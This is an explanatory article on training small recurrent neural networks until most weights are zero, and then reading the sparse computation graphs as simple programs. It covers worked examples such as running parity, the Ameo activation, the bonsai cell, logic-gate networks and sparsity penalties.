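# Growing and reading sparse computation graphs in small recurrent neural networks

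## What a recurrent network is and how it becomes a graph

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its state, to the next step. In most RNNs, every number in the state influences every other through a dense table of weights, and a person reading the table sees no program in it. Training can push nearly all of those weights to exactly zero. The few remaining weights fit in a diagram, and sometimes a reader can use it to write out the procedure the network carries out in a few lines of code. People who grow such networks keep them tiny and train them on tasks that a programmer could solve in minutes, such as delaying a signal by two steps or checking that brackets balance.

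### The update rule

At time step t a plain RNN takes in an input vector xₜ and computes a new state hₜ and an output yₜ:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Each neuron produces one entry of hₜ. It multiplies every number in the previous state by a weight from its row of the matrix W, and every input by a weight from its row of V. It adds up the products, adds its bias (a constant, one entry of b), and applies the activation function f to the total. This function has to be nonlinear, because otherwise the state would just be a weighted sum of past inputs plus a constant. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Another common choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. The output function g is usually one more weighted sum, with or without its own activation function.

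W, V and b stay the same at every step, so a network of fixed size can process a sequence of any length. But its only memory is the hidden state hₜ₋₁, so an earlier input can affect a later output only through those few numbers. For example, the second state is f(W h₁ + V x₂ + b), where h₁ is f(W h₀ + V x₁ + b) and h₀ is a starting value, often all zeros. Writing out four steps this way, called unrolling, gives an ordinary four-layer network whose layers share one set of weights.

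An older paper, *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989), describes the same arrangement in a way that is closer to the drawings. After each letter, the network copies its hidden values onto a set of "context units", which act as extra inputs for the next letter. The state is this stored copy, which stays unchanged until the next step begins.

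A recurrent network can store information from earlier inputs, but training may not teach it to store what it needs. Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings whose last letter depended on the first, while the letters in between were unrelated to either. After 2.4 million letters, the network still rated both possible endings alike. They then trained the same architecture on strings in which the probabilities of the middle letters also depended on the first letter. This time the network got the ending right 66.9% of the time, even on test strings without that bias. Remembering the first letter now helped the network predict the next letter at every step, so training favored keeping it.

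### From weights to edges

Each entry of W connects one number in the old state to one neuron, and each entry of V connects one input to one neuron. The computation graph has a node for every neuron, state, input and output, and a solid edge for every nonzero weight, labelled with its value. Zero weights add nothing to any sum, so leaving out their edges doesn't change what the network computes. Dashed edges run from neurons to state nodes and represent values carried to the next time step. The solid edges form no loops, so a reader can trace the computation within one step from the inputs and states to the output.

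*Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, a 2022 post by the programmer Casey Primozic, gives a small example. The network should output 1 when the current input bit and the previous one are both 1. Its state neuron has weight 1 on the input and weight 0 on the old state, so it stores the current bit, and the graph draws an edge to it from the input but none from the old state. The output neuron reads the input directly, which departs slightly from the formula above, and adds a third of the new bit to a third of the stored one. Two ones give 0.67, which rounds to 1, and a single one gives 0.33, which rounds to 0. The full graph has three solid edges and one dashed edge, and it shows a network that remembers the current bit and outputs the AND of that bit and the previous one.

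Most networks do not start out this sparse. With 16 neurons, W has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, so a dense network has 256 recurrent edges, not counting inputs and outputs. One network in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) collection of small trained models, has a recurrent part of this size and 432 weights in total. Removing 90% of the recurrent edges leaves about 26, or between one and two per neuron. Fewer edges make a neuron easier to understand. If every state value is 0 or 1, a neuron that depends on 16 of them has a truth table with 65,536 rows, while one that depends on two has a table with four. A few neurons may still keep many edges, though, and those take the longest to understand.

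A weight must be exactly zero to remove its edge from the graph. A weight of 0.01 is still an edge, and because the network applies it at every step, its effect can build up over a long sequence.

### Running parity

Suppose a network reads a stream of bits and has to report, after each one, whether the number of ones so far is odd. This is the running parity of the stream. One bit of state is enough, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and the update is a single XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it goes like this:

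| Step | Input | State before | State after, also the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR. Call its weights w and v and its bias b. The neuron must stay off when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0, and when both are 1, so w + v + b ≤ 0. It must switch on when only one input is 1, so w + b > 0 and v + b > 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives w + v + 2b ≤ 0, but adding the last two gives w + v + 2b > 0, which is a contradiction. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* points out that XOR and its complement XNOR are the only two of the 16 functions of two bits that a single threshold neuron cannot compute.

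Two threshold neurons, p and q, can compute running parity. Each adds the old parity to the new bit. Neuron p switches on if the total is at least 1, and q switches on if it is 2, so p computes OR, q computes AND, and the new parity is p − q. Since the old parity was also p − q, each neuron has recurrent weights of +1 from p and −1 from q. The input weights are both 1, and the biases are −0.5 for p and −1.5 for q. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the pair (p, q) goes through (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), so p − q gives the correct parities 1, 1, 0, 1. The graph has eight solid edges: four recurrent, two from the input and two to the output.

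How hard a graph is to read depends partly on what a single node can compute. Here, a different activation function shrinks the graph. If the neuron outputs the absolute value of its total, then with weight 1 on the state, weight −1 on the input and no bias, it computes |state − input|, which is XOR for bits. The whole task then needs only one neuron and three solid edges. Primozic tried variations on the absolute value and found that they solved XOR but did poorly on the other logic functions.

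### States and machines

Parity is also about the simplest useful finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. For parity the states are "even" and "odd", a 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Alexander Mordvintsev's *Differentiable Finite State Machines* (2022) opens with a machine that has the same states and transitions but different outputs. It copies its input but replaces every second 1 with a 0, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 1.

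An RNN has no list of states, only numbers. If each of n state values is either 0 or 1, though, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the network can stand in for a machine with up to 2ⁿ states. Another of Mordvintsev's machines delays its input by two steps and needs four states. Under the names A, B, C and D they look arbitrary. Renamed 00, 01, 11 and 10, each one spells out the last two input bits. A network needs just two bits of state for this and two copying operations, while the machine's table has eight rows. For a delay of ten steps the table would have 2,048 rows and the network ten copying operations. A graph can therefore be far shorter than the table of the machine it implements. (State values between 0 and 1 can carry more than one bit each, so with real numbers 2ⁿ is no strict ceiling.)

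More than one pattern can stand for the same machine state. In the two-neuron parity network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both mean "even", and (0, 1) never occurs. The two even patterns differ in whether the last bit was a 1, a detail that parity does not require. Cleeremans and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings from a small artificial grammar to predict each next letter. When they grouped the hidden values by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, but values within each group also varied with the path taken to the node. When the network had more hidden units than the task required, the clear match tended to disappear, although the network could still recognise the strings perfectly. Correct behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what the hidden values represent, and a small network is easier to read partly because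 it has less capacity to store information the task does not need.

### What counts as an explanation

Reverse-engineering a network here means explaining its algorithm in a way that someone can check against the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly describes the aim of the wider field, mechanistic interpretability, as fully understanding the algorithms that networks implement internally. "It computes parity" is not enough, because it is equally true of both networks above. "p computes OR, q computes AND, and their difference is the parity" specifies what each weight does. It also implies that deleting q should leave a network that switches to 1 at the first 1 and stays there, which is what happens when q is deleted.

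Many interpretability methods work from recordings of a network while it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a common approach for RNNs, which is to find points where the state stops changing and approximate the dynamics around them. The paper still calls a full understanding of RNN mechanisms an open problem. A network can also be studied from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives language models a network's weights as text and no way to run it, and calls the task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". Someone with a sparse graph can use both approaches, first tracing the edges and then running the network to check the trace.

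Small RNNs suit this work because a complete account of one is at least conceivable. For the two-neuron parity network, a complete account takes six checks, one for each combination of three reachable patterns and two possible inputs. If all six pass, the network is correct on strings of every length. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model with billions of parameters will probably first need to find it easy to understand a model with a few hundred.

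Test data are also unlimited, since whoever wrote the target function can generate as many strings as they like. Cleeremans and colleagues tested their three-unit network on 70,000 random strings, 20,000 grammatical ones and strings more than 100 letters long, and found no errors. Such testing is useful because a machine trained on too little data can fit it with the wrong rule. Mordvintsev ran the task of deleting every fourth 1 1,000 times, always with the same 17-character training string. Of the 217 four-state machines this produced, only 84 were the intended one. The others fitted the string by some other rule and would fail on new input.

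### Where the idea came from

Researchers were actively studying the link between RNNs and finite-state machines by the early 1990s. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings that did and did not belong to a simple language, then extracted a machine from them. In a second-order network, each weight multiplies a state value and an input value together. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended this to grammars that nobody had specified in advance, and could extract a grammar during training as well as after it. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced some networks' failures on long strings to an unstable internal representation of the machine's states,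 and showed how to build a machine directly into the weights. Extraction produced a machine but could leave the network's weights as hard to interpret as before.

In a June 2022 post, Mordvintsev trained the machine's table directly, without a neural network. The table's entries start as probabilities, and gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error, turns them into a definite table. The update multiplies states by inputs, much as the second-order networks did. A penalty on spreading probability over many states favours small machines, and on the every-second-1 task 978 of 1,000 runs ended with the two-state solution. Primozic read the post and wanted to get the same concise results from full neural networks, which can handle several inputs and outputs at once, while keeping them small enough to draw. He published the outcome, "Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs",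 on 23 July 2023. A bonsai network is a small RNN trained and pruned until only a very sparse graph is left.

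## Choosing the task, the neuron and the recurrent cell

Much of a bonsai network's final shape depends on choices made before training. The task determines how much the network has to remember. The activation function limits what a single node can compute, and the recurrent cell, the wiring that repeats at every time step, limits which values each node can receive.

### Tasks with a known minimum

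Primozic wrote each target function as a short Python program that could generate as much training data as he wanted, so the network could not succeed by memorising a fixed training set. Inputs and outputs are binary, so truth tables apply, but true is coded as +1 and false as −1 instead of the 1 and 0 used in the earlier examples. A false input therefore subtracts its weight from the sum, whereas a 0 would have added nothing. The number 0 now means neither true nor false, which causes a problem at the first time step.

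We can work out in advance the minimum memory that tasks like these need. Two input histories need different states if the same further inputs would require different outputs after each. By this test, the two-step delay needs two bits. Another of Primozic's tasks has three inputs: two operands and a third that, when true, switches the network to the next of four logic gates (XOR, AND, NOR and NAND) to apply to the operands. Keeping track of the current gate also takes two bits. Primozic capped the nesting depth in the bracket task because unlimited nesting would need an unlimited counter. A cap of eight allows nine depths, from zero to eight, so a network whose state values are all binary needs at least four of them.

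The reader can compare the graph with this minimum. Extra state nodes suggest that the network stores something twice or something the task does not need. If there are fewer state nodes than the minimum, at least one must take more than two values.

### The Ameo neuron

Primozic wanted an activation function that would let a single neuron compute all 16 two-input logic functions without error, including XOR and XNOR, which a threshold neuron cannot compute. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* first considers the existing Growing Cosine Unit, x·cos(x). It crosses zero repeatedly, so a single neuron can compute XOR with it. But it has no flat stretches, so it reaches the target values only at isolated points, and its output grows without bound.

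Primozic's own function, Ameo (he posts online as ameo), levels off at both ends and changes direction twice in between. He built the first version from segments of the line y = x. Together with the weights he reports for particular gates, that gives the following formula:

| Total x | Output A(x) |
|---|---|
| −3 or less | −1 |
| −3 to −1 | x + 2 |
| −1 to 1 | −x |
| 1 to 3 | x − 2 |
| 3 or more | 1 |

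The curve starts flat at −1, rises to a peak of 1 at x = −1, falls through the origin to −1 at x = 1, then rises back to 1 and stays there. It crosses zero three times, at −2, 0 and 2, whereas a threshold neuron switches only once.

Now give a neuron two inputs, each with weight 1. Before the bias, the total is −2 if both inputs are false, 0 if exactly one is true, and 2 if both are. The bias slides these three totals along the curve:

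| Bias | Both false | One true | Both true | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | A(−5) = −1 | A(−3) = −1 | A(−1) = 1 | AND |
| −1 | A(−3) = −1 | A(−1) = 1 | A(1) = −1 | XOR |
| 1 | A(−1) = 1 | A(1) = −1 | A(3) = 1 | XNOR |
| 3 | A(1) = −1 | A(3) = 1 | A(5) = 1 | OR |

A single neuron with the same curve can compute many functions of three inputs, including parity. With three weights of 1 and no bias, the totals for zero, one, two and three true inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 1.

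Primozic's own example is the conditional that programmers write as a ? b : c, which returns b if a is true and c otherwise. He solves it with weights of −1 on a, 3 on b and 2 on c, and a bias of −1:

| a | b | c | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 3 | true |
| true | true | false | −1 | true |
| true | false | true | −3 | false |
| true | false | false | −7 | false |
| false | true | true | 5 | true |
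| false | true | false | 1 | false |
| false | false | true | −1 | true |
| false | false | false | −5 | false |

No threshold neuron can do this. It would have to output true for the second and seventh rows and false for the third and sixth. In each pair, every input is true in one row and false in the other, so adding the two rows' totals gives the same result for both pairs, whatever the weights. The totals for one pair therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the totals for the other pair are both below it.

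When Primozic trained single neurons on functions like this one, the weights drifted towards whole numbers, so he searched whole-number weights by brute force. The search found exact solutions for 224 of the 256 three-input functions. For the other 32, a neuron can get the sign right in all eight rows of the truth table, but some of its outputs are not exactly ±1. These errors may matter more in a recurrent network, because the next step takes the inexact value as input.

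### What it costs in training

Gradient descent needs a slope, and the first version of Ameo has none below −3 or above 3. It also reaches its inner peak and trough only at single points, so a neuron that relies on them needs exactly the right weights. Primozic's second version replaced the straight segments with pieces of y = x⁴, which stay close to ±1 over a wider range, and optionally gave the flat ends a slight tilt. The curved pieces made near-solutions more common but added new stretches with almost no slope. The final version blends the two shapes in an adjustable ratio.

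The changes of direction can make training harder. A neuron on the wrong side of a peak gets a gradient that leads away from the solution, and Primozic found that training could get stuck there, especially with small batches or low learning rates. The Adam optimiser, which carries some momentum from earlier steps, helped it escape. Single-neuron results were so sensitive to starting values and settings that he could not say clearly how well neurons using the function learned. Larger networks trained more easily, perhaps because they are more likely to contain a few neurons that start near a useful gate.

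Random starting weights also make some gates more likely than others. Primozic drew 100 million random three-input neurons and counted the functions they computed. The most common function appeared over 3 million times and the rarest 3,331 times, and the functions that need the most AND and OR gates to build were among the rarest. So even if a neuron can represent a function, its starting weights may be far from any that compute it.

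Ameo also affects the choice of sparsity penalty. Its gates need weights of 1, 2 or 3, and a penalty proportional to a weight's size discourages weights that large.

### The bonsai cell

Primozic started from the simplest recurrent cell in the TensorFlow library, in which the new state and the output are the same vector. He changed it so that two separate sets of neurons read the current inputs xₜ and the old states sₜ₋₁:

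sₜ = A(R[xₜ, sₜ₋₁] + r)

oₜ = A(Q[xₜ, sₜ₋₁] + q)

The square brackets join inputs and states into one list. The recurrent weights R and biases r produce the next state. The output weights Q and biases q produce the values the cell passes to another cell or to a final layer that forms the network's output. Within a time step, both sets of neurons use the old state. Each state node takes the value of its recurrent neuron, along a dashed edge, only when the step ends.

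**Separate weights** let the network output a value without storing it, or store one without outputting it. For a one-step delay, the standard cell's new state has to contain both the previous input, because the output is read from the new state, and the current input, which the next step will need. With binary values, that takes two state nodes. In the bonsai cell, one state node stores the current input while an output neuron reads the old value, so the graph needs one fewer state node and one fewer dashed edge. The equations also match a finite-state machine's table, which lists the next state and the output separately.

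The separation can also add edges. For running parity, the next state and the output are both the XOR of the old state and the new bit. A standard cell with one Ameo neuron computes this XOR once and uses three solid edges, including the one to the output. The bonsai cell uses five because it needs a recurrent neuron and an output neuron that both compute the same XOR.

**One operation per node** affects how the graph is drawn more than what it computes. The standard cell multiplies inputs and states by separate weight matrices and adds the results, so a literal graph would need extra nodes for the addition. Concatenating the inputs and states first gives the same result in a single sum. Every neuron in the graph then takes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies the activation function, so readers have only one rule to learn.

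**Trainable initial states** let a network learn the state it starts from. Networks commonly start with every state at 0, but with Ameo this can leave a neuron stuck there. Suppose the parity neuron, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, starts from state 0. A true input gives a total of 0 and a false input gives −2. Ameo returns 0 for both, so the state stays at 0. If the neuron starts at −1, meaning "even", its output is correct from the first bit.

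A network whose states always start at zero would have to learn to recognise the first step and treat it differently. Primozic compares this to writing a loop without being allowed to set its variables beforehand, and estimates that the extra branch could take dozens of parameters. He let gradient descent adjust the starting values along with the weights. The starting values add no nodes or edges, and in his experience learning them made the graphs smaller and easier to understand. They also give the network more ways to encode its memory, since a state can hold the opposite of a bit as long as it starts with the opposite value. A reader has to check the starting values, because two graphs with the same edges can behave differently if those values differ.

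### ReLU neurons

ReLU is much simpler. Each neuron is either off or passes its total through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole update is a weighted sum plus a constant. The sum changes when the pattern changes, so the network is called piecewise linear. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns per step, though a long sequence can pass through many combinations of them.

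Ameo's first version is piecewise linear too, and four ReLU neurons that share one weighted sum x can reproduce it exactly:

A(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 3) − 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3)

So one Ameo node can replace up to four ReLU nodes, but most gates do not use the whole curve. With bits coded as 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons are enough to compute XOR as ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

ReLU works better than Ameo when the task involves numbers. A network can keep a running maximum m by computing x + ReLU(m − x) for each new number x, whereas Ameo can't output values beyond ±1 unless its ends are given a slope. But nothing caps a ReLU state, so a neuron that feeds back to itself with weight 1.1 multiplies its value more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

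Pinto and Tavares (2024) point out in *PReLU* that a small change to ReLU lets a single layer compute XOR. PReLU multiplies negative totals by a trainable slope instead of setting them to 0. With a slope of −1 it becomes the absolute value, the same function that reduced running parity to one neuron. XOR alone is therefore a weak reason to choose anything as elaborate as Ameo. The better reason is the range of other functions that a single Ameo neuron can compute exactly.

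### Nodes that learn to be gates

In a differentiable logic gate network, each neuron is a logic gate with exactly two inputs. The designer usually picks the inputs at random and then keeps them fixed, while training determines which of the 16 two-input gates the neuron becomes. Petersen and colleagues introduced these networks in 2022, without recurrence.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between gates directly, so training uses a smooth stand-in. Signals can take any value between 0 and 1. AND becomes the product ab and OR becomes a + b − ab, which agree with the real gates whenever a and b are 0 or 1. Each node has 16 trainable scores z₁ to z₁₆, and its output is a weighted average of all 16 gates:

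output = Σ pₗ gₗ(a, b), where pₗ = exp(zₗ) / Σₕ exp(zₕ)

After training, each node keeps the gate with the largest p and discards the rest. The resulting graph is sparse by construction, and each node has two input edges and a familiar gate name. Some of the 16 gates ignore one or both inputs, so training can in effect remove edges. However, the graph needs more nodes than one built with Ameo. For example, the conditional a ? b : c takes three gates but only one Ameo node.

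*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) presents the first recurrent version, trained to translate English sentences of up to 16 words into German. The soft network scored 5.00 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations. A plain RNN scored 4.59, and a GRU, an RNN with learned controls over what its state keeps, scored 5.41. With one gate per node, the logic gate network's score fell to 4.39, below the plain RNN. All of these translations are very poor, so the comparison mainly shows that gates can learn a recurrent task at all.

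The logic network did better at repeating a sentence after a delay. With a delay of up to four words, it was over 97% accurate, while both of the networks it was compared with were below 55%. At a delay of 12 words, its accuracy was 64.6%, against 28.1% for the GRU. But the discrete translation network has about 1.5 million gates, which is too many for its graph to be readable even with a label on every node.

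Rounding causes a loss because it changes what a node outputs. On inputs of 1 and 0, a node that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 during training, but 0 after it is rounded to AND. If the node feeds the state, every later step then starts from a different value. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, found rounding each node separately inadequate for recurrent cells for this reason. Their gates have a third value for "unknown", and their networks predict whether a simulated agent in a maze will satisfy a timed rule, such as heading for the goal until it gets there.

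To fix this, they run the soft network on training examples and record its predictions. They then go through the gates one at a time, from output to input, and choose the replacement for each that best preserves those predictions. They repeat this until nothing improves, usually after three to seven passes. Even so, results varied widely. In one case accuracy fell from 77.9% to 55.4%, and in another the discrete circuit was one percentage point more accurate than the soft network.

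Damera and colleagues also choose the state size to suit the task, much as the minimum memory sets it for the bonsai tasks. They use w state entries for a rule that a condition must hold throughout a window of w steps. They present this as a lower bound, but long windows need fewer entries, since a network can count the steps since the condition last failed instead of storing every result.

Rounding can do badly even when every node is nearly certain of its gate. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that as the number of nodes grows, each can come arbitrarily close to certainty while the rounded network stays a fixed distance from the best discrete one, even if the soft network was optimal. In tests on image classifiers, a node's uncertainty was a poor predictor of how much the loss would change when the node was rounded. An estimate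 based on the gradient of the loss predicted this change well when the node was rounded to its most likely gate, but was unreliable for picking a different gate. Those networks were large and had no recurrence. In a graph of ten gates, a person could try all 150 single replacements and measure the effect of each.

### Fewer nodes, harder nodes

In the online discussion of *Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs*, Adam Pearce wrote that the exotic activation "almost feels like cheating", because he would rather let the model discover useful structures and then try to understand them. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed and asked whether a hand-engineered function adds interpretability. He was also concerned that the large weights take more information to specify, and suggested penalising the network's total bits or using binary weights.

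Primozic replied that by "large" he meant anything above 1, and that whole-number weights and biases can represent almost all the gates. A network restricted to whole numbers would be fully discrete, which he called the ultimate goal of the work. Many neurons reached whole-number weights on their own, but he could not get entire networks to do so except in very simple examples. He did not directly answer the question about interpretability.

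Ameo reduces the number of nodes needed. Running parity takes two threshold neurons and eight solid edges, but only one Ameo neuron and three edges in a standard cell. However, each Ameo neuron is harder to read. An input with a positive weight can only push a threshold neuron's output towards true, but it can push an Ameo neuron's output either way, depending on where the total lies. AND, XOR, XNOR and OR all had weights of 1 and 1 in the table above, so their edges look identical and only the bias differs. Even a single edge can mislead, because with no bias, a weight of 1 turns true into false and a weight of −1 copies the input.

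This is a small nuisance for a node with two or three binary inputs, because the reader only has to work out four or eight totals and label the node with the gate's name. After that, the reader no longer needs the curve. The method becomes harder to use as a node gains inputs. In Primozic's network for the four-mode task, two neurons had six inputs each, which meant a 64-row truth table for each neuron, and he did not work out how that part of the network produced its answers.

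It can also fail to show what a neuron does. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Primozic trained a non-recurrent network with Ameo in its first layer to add two 8-bit numbers. The smallest version that worked had 422 parameters, and he could not get a network that size to learn the task with a standard activation, tanh, throughout. He expected to find a circuit of logic gates, but the first-layer neurons were computing scaled sums of the two numbers, using weights that doubled from one bit to the next. Ameo's rise and fall turned each sum into a wave that tracked a binary digit of the answer. A truth table over all 16 inputs would have hidden this pattern. When Primozic replaced Ameo with a sine function, the network learned much the same solution.

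That result gives some support to both sides. The stronger neuron made a smaller network possible, and Primozic could explain that network. But part of his explanation was the shape of the curve he had supplied, which is close to Pearce's complaint. Counting nodes and edges leaves out the curve's contribution, whereas when networks are evolved for minimum description length, each type of unit they use adds bits to their score.

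## Training a network until most of its weights are zero

Ordinary training measures only how wrong a network's outputs are. A 16-neuron network that uses all 256 of its recurrent weights can score as well as one that uses 20, so nothing pushes gradient descent towards the smaller graph. The usual remedy is a regulariser, a second term that grows as the weights move away from zero:

total loss = task loss + penalty

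Each training step moves every weight slightly down the slope of this total. A weight that the task needs settles where the slopes of the task loss and the penalty cancel. If the task does not need the weight, only the penalty's slope remains, and the weight drifts towards zero. The shape of the penalty determines how cleanly this separates useful weights from useless ones.

### Two standard penalties

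The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Its slope shrinks as a weight approaches zero, so it tends to leave many small weights and few zeros. It also favours duplication, because one edge with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two edges of 0.5 that carry the same signal add 0.25 each, or 0.5 together.

The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, |w|. Its slope is equally steep for large and small weights, so it can push a useless weight all the way to zero. This makes L1 the common choice for sparsity, but it didn't work well for Primozic. His best guess was that it conflicted with the large weights that Ameo needs. L1 penalizes a useful weight of 1.5 fifteen times as much as a weight of 0.1, although each is one edge in the graph. Reducing the 1.5 to 1.4 lowers the penalty as much as deleting the 0.1, but only the deletion makes the graph simpler.

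Shrinking weights can also break a gate. The Ameo parity neuron starts at −1 for "even". If L1 holds its two weights at 0.9 instead of 1 while the bias stays at −1, each false input makes the new state 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1. False inputs should leave the parity unchanged, but the state rises from −1 to −0.8, −0.62, −0.46, −0.31, −0.18, −0.06 and then 0.04, so after seven consecutive false inputs the output is "odd". The task loss counteracts this if the training sequences are long enough to expose the error, but the weights still settle slightly short of their ideal values.

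### A nearly flat cost per edge

Primozic wanted a penalty that costs about the same for any weight that is clearly not zero. With the settings in his code, one weight w costs

p(w) = 0.1·[tanh(100(|w| − 0.1)) + 1] + 0.001·|w|

and the penalty for a tensor (here, one table of weights) is the average of p(w) over all its entries. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the factor of 100 squeezes that rise into a narrow band around 0.1.

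| Size of weight | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2005 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.2015 | 0.001 |

The penalty on a weight of 1.5 is now only half a percent larger than the penalty on a weight of 0.5, so the total penalty is about 0.2 times the number of edges.

Gradient descent can't minimize a pure count of nonzero weights, because the count has no slope. The tanh term has almost the same problem. At a weight of 0.5 its slope is less than 10⁻³³, so an unnecessary weight of that size would stay there. Primozic therefore kept a very small L1 term, whose slope of 0.001 moves the weight down to the band around 0.1. In that band the tanh term, with a slope 10,000 times as steep, pushes the weight down further, and below the band L1 reduces it to zero. L1 alone could also give a weight of 0.5 a penalty of 0.2, but its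 coefficient would have to be 0.4, and it would pull 400 times as hard on every useful weight.

Averaging shrinks the already small slope further, to about 0.000004 for each weight in a table of 256. Under plain gradient descent, a slope that small would hardly move the weight. Primozic used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A tiny slope that always has the same sign can then produce a step of ordinary size, as long as larger and noisier gradients from the task do not outweigh it.

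Averaging the penalty over a table's edges also makes the threshold for pruning an edge depend on the table's size. Deleting one edge from a table of 256 lowers the penalty by about 0.0008, so it reduces the total loss only if the task loss rises by less than that. In a table of 16, deleting an edge lowers the penalty by 0.0125, so the same settings prune much harder. Dividing a table's penalty by 0.2 gives roughly the share of its edges still in use, so a penalty of 0.02 means that about 10% are left.

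Primozic trained a four-neuron network to delay its input by one step. The unwanted weights all ended below 0.0005 in size, and the others lay between 0.49 and 1.57. None of the unwanted weights was exactly zero, but they were smaller than the others by a factor of about a thousand or more, so it was easy to tell which ones to delete.

The penalty does little to encourage merging duplicate edges. If two edges of 0.5 carry the same signal into a neuron, replacing them with one edge of 1 would lower the penalty by 0.2 before averaging. But shifting weight gradually from one edge to the other, through 0.4 and 0.6 and then 0.3 and 0.7, leaves the L1 term unchanged, and the tanh term is flat in this range. The penalty therefore has no gradient toward merging the edges until one of the weights is already close to 0.1. This may be why training did not combine some redundant inputs in Primozic's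 network for the four-mode task, which disappointed him.

### The late collapse

Even with the new penalty, Primozic's first graphs were too messy to read. His networks were small, and the loss usually stopped falling within 5 to 15 minutes. By then a network typically got every validation example right, so he stopped training and pruned it.

Primozic then happened to leave a run going while he was out for a few hours. The task loss stayed almost exactly at zero. The penalty sat on a plateau for thousands of batches and then suddenly dropped, with no change in the settings. The network could already do the task, but now it did so with far fewer nonzero weights. Primozic called this vital to getting very sparse networks.

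Primozic compared the collapse to grokking, though he allowed that it might not be "true" grokking. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as generalisation that arrives abruptly, long after a model has fitted its training data. The bonsai networks, by contrast, had unlimited fresh data and were already correct on new examples before the collapse, so the late change was in their number of edges.

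He could reproduce the collapse only under certain conditions, which he thought were much like those other people had listed for grokking. Two matter in his explanation:

- **The Adam optimiser.** Its momentum might let a network accept a higher loss for a while in order to reach a lower one later.
- **Batches that are not too large.** Random differences between small batches might knock the weights out of a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse.

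Training also has to continue, with the penalty on, long after the outputs are right. Primozic said his idea about momentum came from looking at many loss plots and that he had no data to support it. No controlled test supports either explanation.

The closest controlled evidence comes from networks without recurrence. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small ReLU network to add two numbers modulo 97, using 40% of all possible pairs. A small L1 penalty was enough to produce grokking, and weaker penalties made it come later. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training with a weak penalty goes through two phases. The weights first move to a nearby solution that fits the data. Once the task's slope has almost vanished, the penalty gradually takes over, and it needs a number of steps proportional to

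1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

to get close to its minimum. Halving the penalty should therefore double the wait.

This matches the order of events in Primozic's run and suggests that stopping at perfect accuracy meant stopping at the end of the first phase. It is only a partial explanation, because the theorem covers plain gradient descent and Primozic used Adam. The theorem also gives the time the penalty takes to fall but doesn't show that the fall will be sudden.

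The shape of Primozic's penalty could explain some of the suddenness. If every weight in a table shrank from 1.5 to 0.2, the penalty would fall by less than 1%, from 0.2015 to 0.2002. If they all then shrank to 0.05, it would fall by more than 99.9%. Weights can therefore be shrinking steadily during a plateau in the penalty. Duplicate edges could also explain the suddenness, if noise from small batches shifted weight back and forth between them until one happened to reach the steep band. Recording individual weights during the plateau, over many runs and several batch sizes, would help distinguish these explanations.

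### Removing whole states

A penalty on individual weights can leave a state node connected by a single edge. Group lasso avoids this by grouping related weights and penalising each group's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The penalty shrinks this length at a constant rate, much as L1 shrinks a single weight, so the weights in a group tend to reach zero together.

*Learning Intrinsic Sparse Structures within Long Short-Term Memory* (2017) applied this to LSTMs, a type of RNN with learned gates that control its memory. It gave each hidden unit its own group of weights, so that removing a group made the state one number shorter. The method pushed many groups close to zero but rarely kept them at exactly zero, because each training step changed the weights again. In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off below which weights are treated as zero.

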